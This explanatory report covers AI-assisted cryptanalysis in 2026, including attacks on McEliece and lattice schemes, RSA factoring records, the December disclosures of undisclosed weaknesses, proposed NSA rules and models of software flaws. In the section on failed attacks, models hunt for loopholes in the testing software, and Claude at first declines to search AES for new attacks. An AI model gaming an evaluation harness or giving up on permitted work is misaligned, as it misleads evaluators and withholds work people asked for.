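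The attack is still far from usable. The attacker must persuade someone to encrypt 2^105 chosen blocks, or about 6 × 10^32 bytes, under one key, and then do about 2^89 cipher operations. Green considered the attack much less interesting than the HAWK result. He also doubted that anyone could be sure of the speedup, because nobody can run either the old attack or the new one.

This result also cost about $100,000. Mythos reached the main idea after three days and produced about a billion tokens (pieces of text) in all. Anthropic then needed two researchers and nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct.

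Two other attacks from the same project were easier to check because an ordinary computer can run them. LEA is an international standard cipher for small devices, with 24 rounds in its 128-bit version. The best earlier attack on 13 of those rounds needed about 2^98 pairs of messages. Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted messages and finishes in under an hour on a desktop. It also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, a finalist in the AES contest. Its improvements to attacks on the cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions SHA-1 and Poseidon were all less than tenfold.

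The full versions of these ciphers have lost very little security. But the LEA result shows how quickly the estimated computation needed to attack a reduced cipher can fall. Full LEA has 11 more rounds protecting it.

### McEliece

AI contributed much less to the August attack on McEliece. In McEliece, a key's owner picks an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to data so that a recipient can repair damage. The owner publishes a scrambled description of the code that looks random. A sender uses it to encode a message, then deliberately adds errors that only the owner should be able to remove.

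*Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell a McEliece public key from a random table of bits. The method removes one column, finds polynomials that fit all the other columns in a particular way, and checks whether they also fit the missing one. They always fit if the table is a real key, because of its hidden structure, but often don't if the table is random.

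The attack's running time is quasipolynomial, meaning that it grows as n^O(log n) for a key of size n. If an attack takes exactly n^(log₂ n) steps, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 raises the attacker's work from 2^100 to 2^121. If it took 2^n steps, the same doubling would raise the work from 2^1,024 to 2^2,048. As keys get larger, the work of a quasipolynomial attack still grows faster than the honest user's work, but the defender gains far less from each increase in key size than against an exponential attack.

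*A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding* (Ivezic, 2026) gives estimates for the versions NIST considered. Recognizing a key would take 2^114 to 2^124 operations and 13 to 380 exabytes of memory (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Decrypting a message by the usual methods would take 2^151 to 2^287 operations. But recognizing a key doesn't reveal messages, and McEliece's designers never claimed that their keys look random. Ghoshal and colleagues also outlined a way to decrypt messages that depends on unproven assumptions. They could not test it from start to finish, and they described the resources it would need as "far beyond practical reach."

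According to their disclosure of AI use, which Ivezic summarizes, people found the main results by trial and error. The idea came from a failed attempt to build a database that people could search without revealing what they were looking for. OpenAI's Codex then checked the results, made the attack more efficient, drafted some of the proofs and wrote the code for experiments.

AI Frontiers' statement that the computation needed to find a key had fallen below NIST's thresholds needs qualification. *Bit Operation Cost of "Holdout" Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece* (Saarinen, 2026) estimates that recovering a key takes 2^127 to 2^145 operations, which is below the level NIST expects for each version. But the estimate assumes that the tests reveal enough of the key's hidden values, and it leaves out the work of moving data in and out of memory. *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound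 against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack* (Apon, 2026) reports experiments that contradict an assumption behind another proposed key-recovery attack.

NIST did not choose McEliece as a standard, partly because its public keys are so large, but the international standards body ISO approved it in June 2026. The VPN company Mullvad uses it in a hybrid with ML-KEM.

### RSA-260 and RSA-896

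On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a factor of RSA-260, a 260-digit (862-bit) number from a list that RSA Security published in 1991 for people to factor. The record as of 2020 was 250 digits. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that Lu had apparently used no AI and had probably tested prime numbers one after another. He can't have done it that way, because there are about 10^127 primes as long as the factor. According to a later report by kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu had help from AI agents and graphics processors.

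Sixteen days later, Weis (2026) published the factors of an 896-bit number in *RSA-896*. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Weis is an Anthropic researcher and used idle GPUs. Eisele (2026) explains in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Claude's contribution was to adapt existing factoring software to run on those GPUs. The computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or one GPU running for 30 years.

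*Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the records, attributes them to faster engineering rather than new mathematics. It estimates that a 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, is about 3.5 × 10^10 times harder to factor than RSA-896. At the speed Weis achieved, that would take about a trillion GPU-years, or a million years on a million GPUs. A 1,024-bit key is only about 30 times harder to factor than RSA-896, by the number field sieve formula given earlier, so it would take roughly 900 GPU-years. Several companies could afford that much computing, and any old equipment that still relies on 1,024-bit keys is exposed to them.

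In late November, a rumor spread that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reported that six AI-written papers from Google were a likely source. The papers proved how long the number field sieve takes to factor a number, but did not make it faster. Mathematicians had previously needed unproven assumptions to establish its running time.

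### The November lattice papers

On November 30, Anthropic published four papers about lattices. The most prominent presents a quantum attack on the kind of problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two main post-quantum standards. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found the attack. The other three papers support the security of lattice methods.

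The title of the attack paper came out a few hours early. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who knew about the work, had posted a hash of the title so he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono had two AI models suggest plausible titles until one of the titles matched the hash. This didn't require any flaw in the hash function, because a hash can't hide text that someone can guess.

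In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) first concluded from a paper's title that some of the main post-quantum methods were "not really 'post-quantum' at all." He qualified this after seeing the paper, because the computation the attack needs depends heavily on a number that the title mentions only in passing.

ML-KEM's lattices have a repeating structure. They consist of blocks, and within each block one row of 256 numbers determines all the others, which makes keys shorter and calculations faster. If n is the size of a block and k is the rank, roughly the number of blocks along one side, the attack takes about

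n^(poly(k) × log n)

steps, where poly(k) is some fixed power of k. If k stays the same and the blocks get larger, the cost is quasipolynomial, as with McEliece. But ML-KEM keeps n at 256 in every version and gets more security by raising k from 2 to 3 or 4. The attack's cost still rises exponentially with a power of k, so the standard grows in the direction that helps the attacker least.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers set up to assess reported breaks, received the results two weeks before publication. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the scale of the attack "galactic." The attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks on these standards need vastly less computation and are still far out of practical reach. Ryan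 (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also states that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

CIRG still took the paper seriously. It expects researchers to improve the attack soon, though nobody knows whether the improvements will make the actual standards easier to break. Anthropic said that its "long-term confidence" in the two standards had fallen, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026). CIRG also mentions a separate line of attack that runs on ordinary computers and takes slightly less than exponential time against structured lattices. It builds on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about the minimum time computers need to solve certain logic problems.

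The same research made lattices without the repeating structure look more secure. Anthropic reported no better attack on them, quantum or otherwise, and CIRG wrote that the other findings strengthen their theoretical foundation. CIRG considers this "meaningful evidence" that the main systems built on these lattices can resist quantum computers.

CIRG recommends that organizations keep moving to post-quantum methods, because far smaller quantum computers could break the older ones. It also recommends using the highest security level they can manage, combining methods based on different mathematics, and making each method easy to replace. Anthropic says the weaknesses that it and OpenAI have not published are unrelated to these papers.

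### Could AI end public-key encryption?

AI Frontiers argued in September that cryptanalysis suits AI for the same reason programming and mathematics do. Developers can check automatically whether an attack recovered the key, so they can reward a model for each success during training. They can also weaken a cipher until a model can break it, then make the exercises harder as the model improves. And a model will work through every tedious lead, which human experts don't have time to do.

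The essay then goes much further, suggesting that any mathematical structure simple enough to let strangers agree on a secret may also be simple enough to let an eavesdropper find it. In that case we live in Minicrypt, and AI may find the algorithms that prove it. The essay adds that the public might never hear of such a discovery, because a government could order the company that made it to keep it secret.

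HAWK is a good example of what cheap labor can do. The argument about checkable answers holds for attacks that someone can run, but many important results in cryptanalysis describe attacks that nobody can run. Checking the AES attack took about four times as long as finding it. Green thinks verification is now the bottleneck, because models are better at producing results that look real than real ones. People also make such mistakes. Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* recounts how Daniel Simon announced a fast quantum algorithm for a lattice-related problem in August, which alarmed cryptographers for about a week before it was found to be wrong. Proof-checking software can catch errors of reasoning, but an expert still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

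There is little evidence of a general collapse. The attacks on HAWK, McEliece and the structured lattices each exploited extra structure in a particular family of designs, and the lattice standards use that structure mainly for efficiency. Plain lattices are enough for public-key encryption. FrodoKEM, which ISO has also approved, uses them but needs larger keys. If someone broke ML-KEM but not FrodoKEM, strangers could still make secure connections, but those connections would be slower and use more data. AI would have to break plain lattices and every other workable alternative before we had reason to think we live in Minicrypt, and so far its work on plain lattices suggests we don't.

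AI Frontiers' more modest worry, that methods could be broken faster than people replace them, is harder to dismiss. Ivezic counts four main post-quantum families for agreeing on keys. In one week in August, Simon's claim cast doubt on two of them, and Ghoshal and colleagues weakened a third. Simon's claim failed, but anyone who had to choose a replacement that week would not have known that it would. Neither result affected the fourth, HQC, but NIST does not expect to publish its standard until 2027.

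Green had drawn a more hopeful conclusion in July. The world is still replacing RSA and elliptic curves, so many new designs are under review and few systems depend on them. A strong public attack does the most good at this stage, because designers can easily drop a bad method, as they did with HAWK, and the methods that survive deserve more trust. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines every hard problem that public-key cryptography could use.

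Green's argument applies much better to candidate algorithms than to standards. ML-KEM is already in wide use, so an attack on it now would come too late for it to be replaced easily, though hybrids would limit the immediate damage. The argument also depends on attackers publishing what they find. A spy agency that finds a weakness with its own model has a strong reason to let the migration go ahead. By October, Green himself was less hopeful.

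### What a failed attack shows

If survival is what earns a method trust, a strong model's failure to break it ought to count for something. Mythos 5 missed 7 of the 49 known breaks in CryptanalysisBench. Suppose that half of all new designs have a practical flaw and that the model misses flaws at the same rate. Then a failed attack lowers the probability that a design is flawed from 50 percent to

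(0.5 × 1/7) / (0.5 × 1/7 + 0.5) = 12.5 percent

That would be a useful test for $100,000 or less. But the miss rate is probably much higher for unpublished flaws, since the published ones may be in the model's training data. If the model misses three quarters of the unpublished flaws, the probability falls only to about 43 percent.

A model's failure to break a method can be misleading. None of the five models broke SIKE within the time limit, even though Castryck and Decru had published their attack four years earlier. On methods with known breaks, Fluri and colleagues found that models usually identified the right weakness but ran out of time before they had a working program. Some started a general-purpose search that never finished. When a full-strength method looked secure, most models spent their remaining time looking for loopholes in the testing software, so a long failed run may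 contain very little cryptanalysis.

Models can also give up too early. When Anthropic first pointed Claude at AES, Claude declined to look for anything new, saying "there's nothing easy to find." The researcher replied that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. Over the following days he told Claude not to switch to an easier cipher or settle for easy results, and it found the Möbius Bridge. Had he stopped after the first runs, the result would have suggested that AES could resist a leading model. Safeguards can also prevent testing, as when they blocked Fluri and colleagues from testing GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.

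A report that "AI could not break it" means little unless it names the model, states how much computation the model used and which approaches it tried, and gives some evidence that the same setup can find flaws of similar difficulty. CIRG asked AI companies to publish much of this, including which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each. Even a well-documented failed attack goes out of date quickly when new models appear every few months. Cryptographers can reduce this problem by testing each new model on the same systems, which costs far less than assembling another team of human experts.

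## What is known about the undisclosed weaknesses reported in December 2026?

Outside cryptographers can check the attacks on HAWK, McEliece and structured lattices because the people who found them published their methods. In the first week of December 2026, governments and AI companies confirmed that unreleased models had also found weaknesses in cryptography that people use every day. The companies kept those methods secret, and no official statement names the algorithms.

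### The statements of December 2 to 5

The NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director made the first announcement on December 2. They wrote that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin quote the agencies' assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography."

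In a press release the same day, the NSA sounded more worried. It told people who run or supply systems that handle classified information that the discoveries and quantum computing together were "a significant threat" to the cryptography that protects sensitive data. It also told them to list every public-key algorithm they depend on and start replacing the vulnerable ones. Both statements can be right, because an attack that costs a fortune per key can threaten an embassy without endangering online shoppers.

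That night Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's call to migrate. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote in a post that Ma quotes that Cloudflare had received a briefing, that the matter was "a big deal," and that people should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk. Edoardo Persichetti, who studies mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that he was surprised to see such a warning from the NSA (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

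On December 3, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the research "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) thinks NIST meant the published lattice papers. If so, NIST has not yet commented on the undisclosed findings. It did promise an earlier schedule for retiring the older standards.

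Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, had heard about the discovery from the NSA. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. The center did not change its migration timetable, and Hurst notes that it still recommends a measured approach for most users.

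The fullest account came on December 5, in the joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, which referred to them in its December 2 announcement. According to the companies, the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are not an immediate threat to the public, and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed." Heartbleed, by contrast, was a programming error that the makers of OpenSSL could fix with an update.

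The statement settled whether the government was reacting to the lattice papers, which neither Hurst nor Matishak and Martin could tell on December 2. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, had also noted that the private disclosures might concern discoveries that were already public.

Nobody has officially said yet which algorithms have the weaknesses, how much security they have lost, or what resources an attack would require. The companies withheld the dates of their discoveries and did not say whether they both found the same weakness. Soghoian thinks the underlying question is whether the NSA already knew. Whitehouse's remark that the discovery was new suggests that it did not, but an intelligence agency that had been exploiting such a weakness would be unlikely to admit it.

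### Do the clues point to elliptic curves?

The NSA published a technical advisory with its press release, and cryptographers immediately searched it for hints. The best-known attempt is Filippo Valsorda's *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). Valsorda maintains the cryptography library of the Go programming language, which many internet services use.

The advisory tells operators to record which algorithms each system uses and to check particularly for several that the NSA has not approved. They include:

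- every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, whose names give their size in bits
- EdDSA, a signature method
- pairing-based cryptography, which uses special curves that allow additional operations

P-256, one of the most common curves on the web, is therefore among the algorithms to look for. In practice, EdDSA often means Ed25519, which uses a curve of about the same size, and most pairing-based systems also use groups of roughly 2^256 points. RSA is not on the list. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought," while RSA and P-384 might be good enough for a short time.

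He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers. A new quantum algorithm would be a significant threat only if someone had also made great progress in building quantum computers, and the agencies mentioned none. He saw another sign of urgency in the NSA's acceptance of a widely available hybrid of an elliptic curve and ML-KEM, a type of scheme it had previously advised against.

Hurst, who has worked on many migrations of this kind, was less convinced by the same list. NSA guidance from May 2025 already called for P-384 and for RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect the same choices in the new advisory whether or not anyone had found an attack. He guessed that the agency knows AI is getting better at mathematics and knows how slowly the government replaces equipment. Matishak and Martin add that the advisory never describes the listed algorithms as broken, and that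 none of them was approved for national security systems anyway.

Hurst's objection takes away most of the list's value as evidence, because the list would look much the same if 256-bit curves were sound. The advisory's exception for 2,048-bit RSA, which it allows where older systems need it, is harder to explain by habit, since P-256 is stronger by the usual estimates, at 128 bits of security against 112. An agency that ranked methods by their conventional strength might have made the exception for P-256 instead. But plenty of old equipment can use only RSA, which would explain the exception just as well.

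Better evidence appeared over the following days. Google's plan to drop P-256 certificate authorities from Chrome still allows larger curves and RSA, which fits Valsorda's reading. Soghoian reports that Schneier added a note to a December 3 blog post, saying a reliable source had told him that P-256 was broken. Schneier warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may call a method broken once an attack beats its claimed security, even if nobody could afford to carry it out.

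P-256 and related curves now seem the most likely to be affected, but Schneier's source is anonymous, and Google could be acting out of caution. Prince's advice to distrust RSA as well may reflect what he learned in his briefing, or may just be a simple rule for people who need to migrate anyway.

### Larger keys, a new family, or neither

How much the reported weaknesses undermine the claim that cryptography favors defenders depends on how they scale with key length and how many families of cryptographic methods they affect.

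Longer keys might repair the weakness. As a hypothetical example, if breaking an n-bit curve took 2^(n/3) steps instead of 2^(n/2), a 256-bit curve would offer about 85 bits of security instead of 128. An attacker performing 10^18 steps a second would then need a little over a year to find one key. Moving to a 384-bit curve would restore 128 bits of security but require about 3.4 times as much computation from the user. The attacker's work would still grow exponentially with key length, so Garfinkel and Dafoe's ratio R would still fall toward zero as keys got longer. Defenders would lose some of their margin, as RSA users did each time factoring improved, but the claim would hold almost unchanged.

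The repair would be more burdensome if the attack's running time grew as slowly as that of the number field sieve. Elliptic-curve systems would then need keys several times longer and would lose the advantage in key length that made people prefer them to RSA.

A second possibility is that a whole family of methods fails, as SIKE did, and no practical key length would make it secure. Defenders would have to move to methods based on other mathematics. That move has already begun for key agreement, since most browser connections to Cloudflare use ML-KEM. But recorded traffic would stay exposed, and so would any device that still trusted an old key.

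If the elliptic curve were broken, the security of today's hybrid schemes would also depend on ML-KEM alone, and Anthropic is less confident in ML-KEM's long-term security than it was before November.

Defenders could recover from the loss of a family of algorithms, but partly through luck. The replacements are ready because cryptographers have spent more than a decade preparing for a different threat, quantum computers. If an AI system had found the same weakness in 2012, defenders would have had no standard to move to. In this case their advantage comes from the whole process of designing, testing and replacing algorithms, and it lasts only while that process stays ahead of the attackers.

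In the worst case, every practical public-key method would turn out to be weak, and strangers would need an intermediary to agree on a secret key, as in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt. The claim that mature cryptography favors defenders would then hold for symmetric encryption, but not for most of what made strong encryption available to everyone.

The public evidence counts mainly against a general failure. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and don't have the same weaknesses. The NSA is telling operators of American military and intelligence systems to adopt ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which would be reckless if it knew how to break them. If the agency were promoting a standard that only it could break, as some readers will suspect after Dual_EC_DRBG, it would be risking its own government's secrets on nobody else finding the flaw. Still, this evidence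 doesn't rule out a weakness that the models haven't found yet, and outsiders can't check the companies' assurance without seeing the attacks.

There is much less evidence on whether longer keys would be enough. The NSA suggests P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA as the minimum for root keys when operators update their infrastructure. It would be strange to recommend P-384, even as a stopgap, if a known attack could break it easily. This is slight evidence that larger keys can repair the weakness, at least for now. But Hurst's point applies here too, because the NSA already recommended these minimums.

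### The halts and the proposed rules

Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries a Reuters report, based on two anonymous sources, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work has been in a "holding pattern" since October, according to one of the sources, and Google's nearly stopped in November. The Information reported on November 30 that OpenAI had stopped work on potential breakthroughs in the mathematics behind encryption.

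The companies have not publicly confirmed these pauses. In their joint statement, they mention only restricted access to the findings, tighter security and new safeguards that keep models from helping to attack widely used cryptography. Anthropic published its lattice papers on November 30, so either it had finished that work before the pause or the pause had exceptions.

The NSA has also sent the companies proposed rules. According to Reuters' sources, these could:

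- require a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry
- limit what customers of commercial AI systems can do to find weaknesses in algorithms
- give the NSA a first look at any significant finding

Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be formal requirements, who would enforce them, or how widely they would apply. A clearance requirement would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the export controls of the 1990s. It would also be unusual, because the government normally requires clearances for people who work on its own secrets and has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. American AI companies employ many foreign experts, who would need exemptions or have to leave the work to American colleagues. One source said some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own results if the government classified them.

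*Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) summarizes an Axios report that helps explain the government's motives. According to the report, Anthropic and OpenAI, and to a lesser extent Google, had told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. Officials feared that China could steal the research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to claim the decision about "who sees what when."

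The first look is the hardest proposal to justify, because a spy agency that sees an attack before anyone else can use it until others know enough to defend themselves. Soghoian argues that NIST should speak for the government on these matters, and that independent cryptographers should receive briefings they can discuss in public.

### Should the methods stay secret?

When researchers find a bug in a program, they usually tell its maker in private and publish the details once users can install a fix. If the weakness is in a common algorithm, they have thousands of makers to tell, and replacing the algorithm takes years. In Mosca's inequality, publishing the attack would shorten z, the time until attackers can break the old method, but do little to shorten y, the time needed to replace it. Criminals could use the published attack against websites and devices before their owners could switch.

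Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, has objected that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument in the same statement where they withhold their methods. The two positions are compatible, since a company can keep one attack secret while looking for others. Goldwasser's objection is much stronger against the reported halts. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

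Secret cryptographic discoveries have been rediscovered before, and the intervals may be getting shorter. Outsiders took about 16 years to rediscover differential cryptanalysis and four to rediscover GCHQ's version of RSA. In 2026, two companies separately found weaknesses in deployed cryptography within what they call "recent months." A Reuters source mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Ninety days after the joint statement is March 5, 2027, which is before Chrome's deadline for P-256 and before Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their migration. The estimate is rough, and an equally capable model might not find the same attack, but it gives little reason to expect the weaknesses to stay secret until hospitals and power companies have replaced their equipment.

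Secrecy can still be useful, because a government that rediscovers the attack will probably hide it too and use it on selected targets, while publication would make it available to anyone with enough computing power. Withholding the methods therefore delays criminals more than it delays rival intelligence agencies.

Keeping the names of the algorithms secret is harder to justify. An administrator who doesn't know whether RSA is affected can't tell whether replacing a P-256 key with a 3,072-bit RSA key is a sensible stopgap. Soghoian worries that hurried changes could take important systems offline, in a repeat of the Year 2000 upgrades without the years of planning and testing. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, has tried to calm people by calling the migration a strategic priority, not an emergency.

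Others have already acted on guesses. The price of Bitcoin, which relies on a 256-bit curve, fell sharply after the announcement. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that within hours, four wallets untouched since the currency's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to safer types of address. Naming an algorithm would show attackers where to look, but they already have a good idea after Valsorda's post and Chrome's decision.

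The halts also make the lack of an announced break much weaker evidence that a method is secure, because the companies with the strongest models may stop looking or may have to show the NSA what they find first. This matters most for the post-quantum standards, since the whole world is moving to them and any flaw is easiest to fix before the move is complete. A narrower restriction could keep attacks on the older methods secret while letting the companies continue testing ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

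## Does software security share cryptography's advantage?

A cipher's user can gain a large safety margin just by choosing a longer key, but a web browser has no such setting. It consists of millions of lines of code, and its developers can make it safer only by finding and fixing mistakes or by writing code in ways that prevent them. An attacker may need only one flaw, as with the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, so developers have to close every flaw that an attacker could use.

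In his June 2026 reflection, Schneier called computer security a very fast arms race, in which the balance can tip to the attacker "overnight, and back again the night after." It can shift this quickly because so many people run the same program. A newly discovered flaw exposes all of them at once, and an update protects everyone who installs it.

### A program with 100 flaws

An arms race can still end if one side runs out of moves. In the software model that Garfinkel and Dafoe propose, a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, both at random. The defender fixes everything it finds, so the attacker can use only what the defender missed:

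usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds a share p of them. The attacker then has 100p(1 − p) usable flaws.

| Share each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

When both sides find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can still use nearly all the flaws it finds. Once each side finds more than half, the defender misses so few that the number of flaws the attacker can use shrinks as both sides find more. A tool that helps both sides equally therefore favors the attacker up to the halfway point and the defender after it.

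Their ratio R is the number of flaws the defender finds, divided by the number the attacker must find to expect one the defender has not found. If the defender has found 10 of 100 flaws, R is 9. At 50 flaws, R is 25, because the attacker needs to find only two. At 99, it is just under 1, because the attacker must find all 100. Cryptography differs because R falls with every bit the defender adds to the key, so there is no early stage in which investment by both sides helps the attacker.

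Even the last row of the table is not very safe if one flaw is enough to break in. If each side has a 99 percent chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker still has about a 63 percent chance of having at least one usable flaw. To get that chance below 1 percent, both sides would have to find 99.99 percent of the flaws.

### Do the model's assumptions hold?

The model applies only if a program has a fixed number of flaws that the defender can eventually find and fix. Each program does contain a limited number of mistakes, but nobody knows how many. The 2023 paper *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* connects this question to the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. For similar reasons, no tool can find every flaw in every program, so a defender usually can't tell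 whether any flaws remain.

Firefox shows that a period with few new vulnerability discoveries can be misleading. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Still, anyone who had fixed everything Opus 4.6 found might have thought the job was nearly done, even though those bugs were less than a tenth of the two models' combined total.

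The outcome depends heavily on which side is better at finding flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side searches independently, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If the attacker finds 90 percent of the flaws and the defender finds 10 percent, the attacker can use about 81, but if those rates are reversed, the attacker can use about one. This is the reasoning behind Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview before Anthropic released any model of that class to the public.

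Most defenders are not in such programs. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defense, which leading technology companies do but many others don't. Withers (2025) argues in *Tipping the Scales* that if the best models become expensive to run, defenders may be unable to afford them for all their systems, while attackers can spend their whole budget on one part.

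Defenders would do better than in the model if both sides found the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, but they note that automated tools might tend to find the same flaws. If both sides ran the same tool and it always found the same 50 flaws, the defender would fix all 50 and the attacker would have none left to use.

New code puts the defender at a disadvantage because it brings new flaws. Suppose a program gains five flaws a month and its maker fixes a tenth of the existing ones each month. The number of flaws settles at 50, where the maker fixes five a month and adds five. Doubling the repair rate lowers that number to 25, but not to zero. AI could help by checking code before release, but it also lets companies write much more code.

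*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats the search for a flaw as a race. Each side finds it after a random time, and more effort shortens the average wait. If the attacker's rate of discovery is a and the defender's is m, the attacker gets there first with probability

a / (a + m)

If an attacker and a defender search for a software flaw at equal rates, the attacker finds it first half the time. If the defender searches ten times faster, the attacker finds it first one time in eleven. To halve that chance, the defender has to search about twice as fast, whereas a cipher's user can halve an attacker's chance of guessing the key by adding one bit to it.

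In the paper, the defender can also repair the damage after a break-in. An attacker who expects to lose access quickly may decide the flaw isn't worth looking for, so a defender can benefit from repairing damage quickly without finding every flaw first.

### How many of the flaws found by AI get fixed?

Finding a flaw helps the defender only if someone fixes it, and this is where the model is furthest from what happened in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the results:

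| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Reviewers confirmed 94 percent of the reported flaws they checked, so the models are mostly finding real ones. But 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without review, and some of those may be false alarms.

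Maintainers had patched only about 12 percent of the reported flaws. Anthropic wrote in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes, and that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it strange that almost nothing had been patched and criticized the company for withholding details. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. An earlier tally by the security company VulnCheck counted only 202 fixes, so repairs have at least continued since then.

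If a program has 100 flaws, the attacker and defender each independently find a share p of them, and the defender fixes only a share f of those it finds, the attacker can use 100p(1 − fp) flaws. When p is 99 percent and f is 12 percent, the attacker has about 87 usable flaws, compared with about one if the defender fixes every flaw it finds. When f is half or less, better search by both sides never reduces the number of usable flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, better search therefore comes to favor the defender only if repair keeps up with discovery.

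The 12 percent is a snapshot, and more of the recent reports will lead to patches. Anthropic also misses some fixes that maintainers don't announce. Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. Customers of Anthropic's security tool used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. However, the count of 629 covers patches that maintainers have released, which many users may not have installed.

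Releasing a patch can even help attackers for a while. WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, fixed a flaw on July 17, 2026. The firm that had reported the flaw withheld the technical details to give users time to update. But Searchlight Cyber reports that code demonstrating an attack began to appear within hours, as researchers compared the fixed version with the old one to see what had changed.

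### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. In 2024, researchers found several worrying bugs in it, but nobody could see how to exploit them, so the maintainers left them alone. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that a team at the security company Calif developed working attacks in 2026 with help from AI. The two flaws they used, known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists every PHP version since 5.4, released in 2012, as vulnerable.

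Calif told the PHP Foundation about the vulnerabilities, and the foundation spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before making them public. According to *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026), details leaked before the planned announcement, and the fixes came out on October 21. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that many organizations took their websites offline that day as a precaution.

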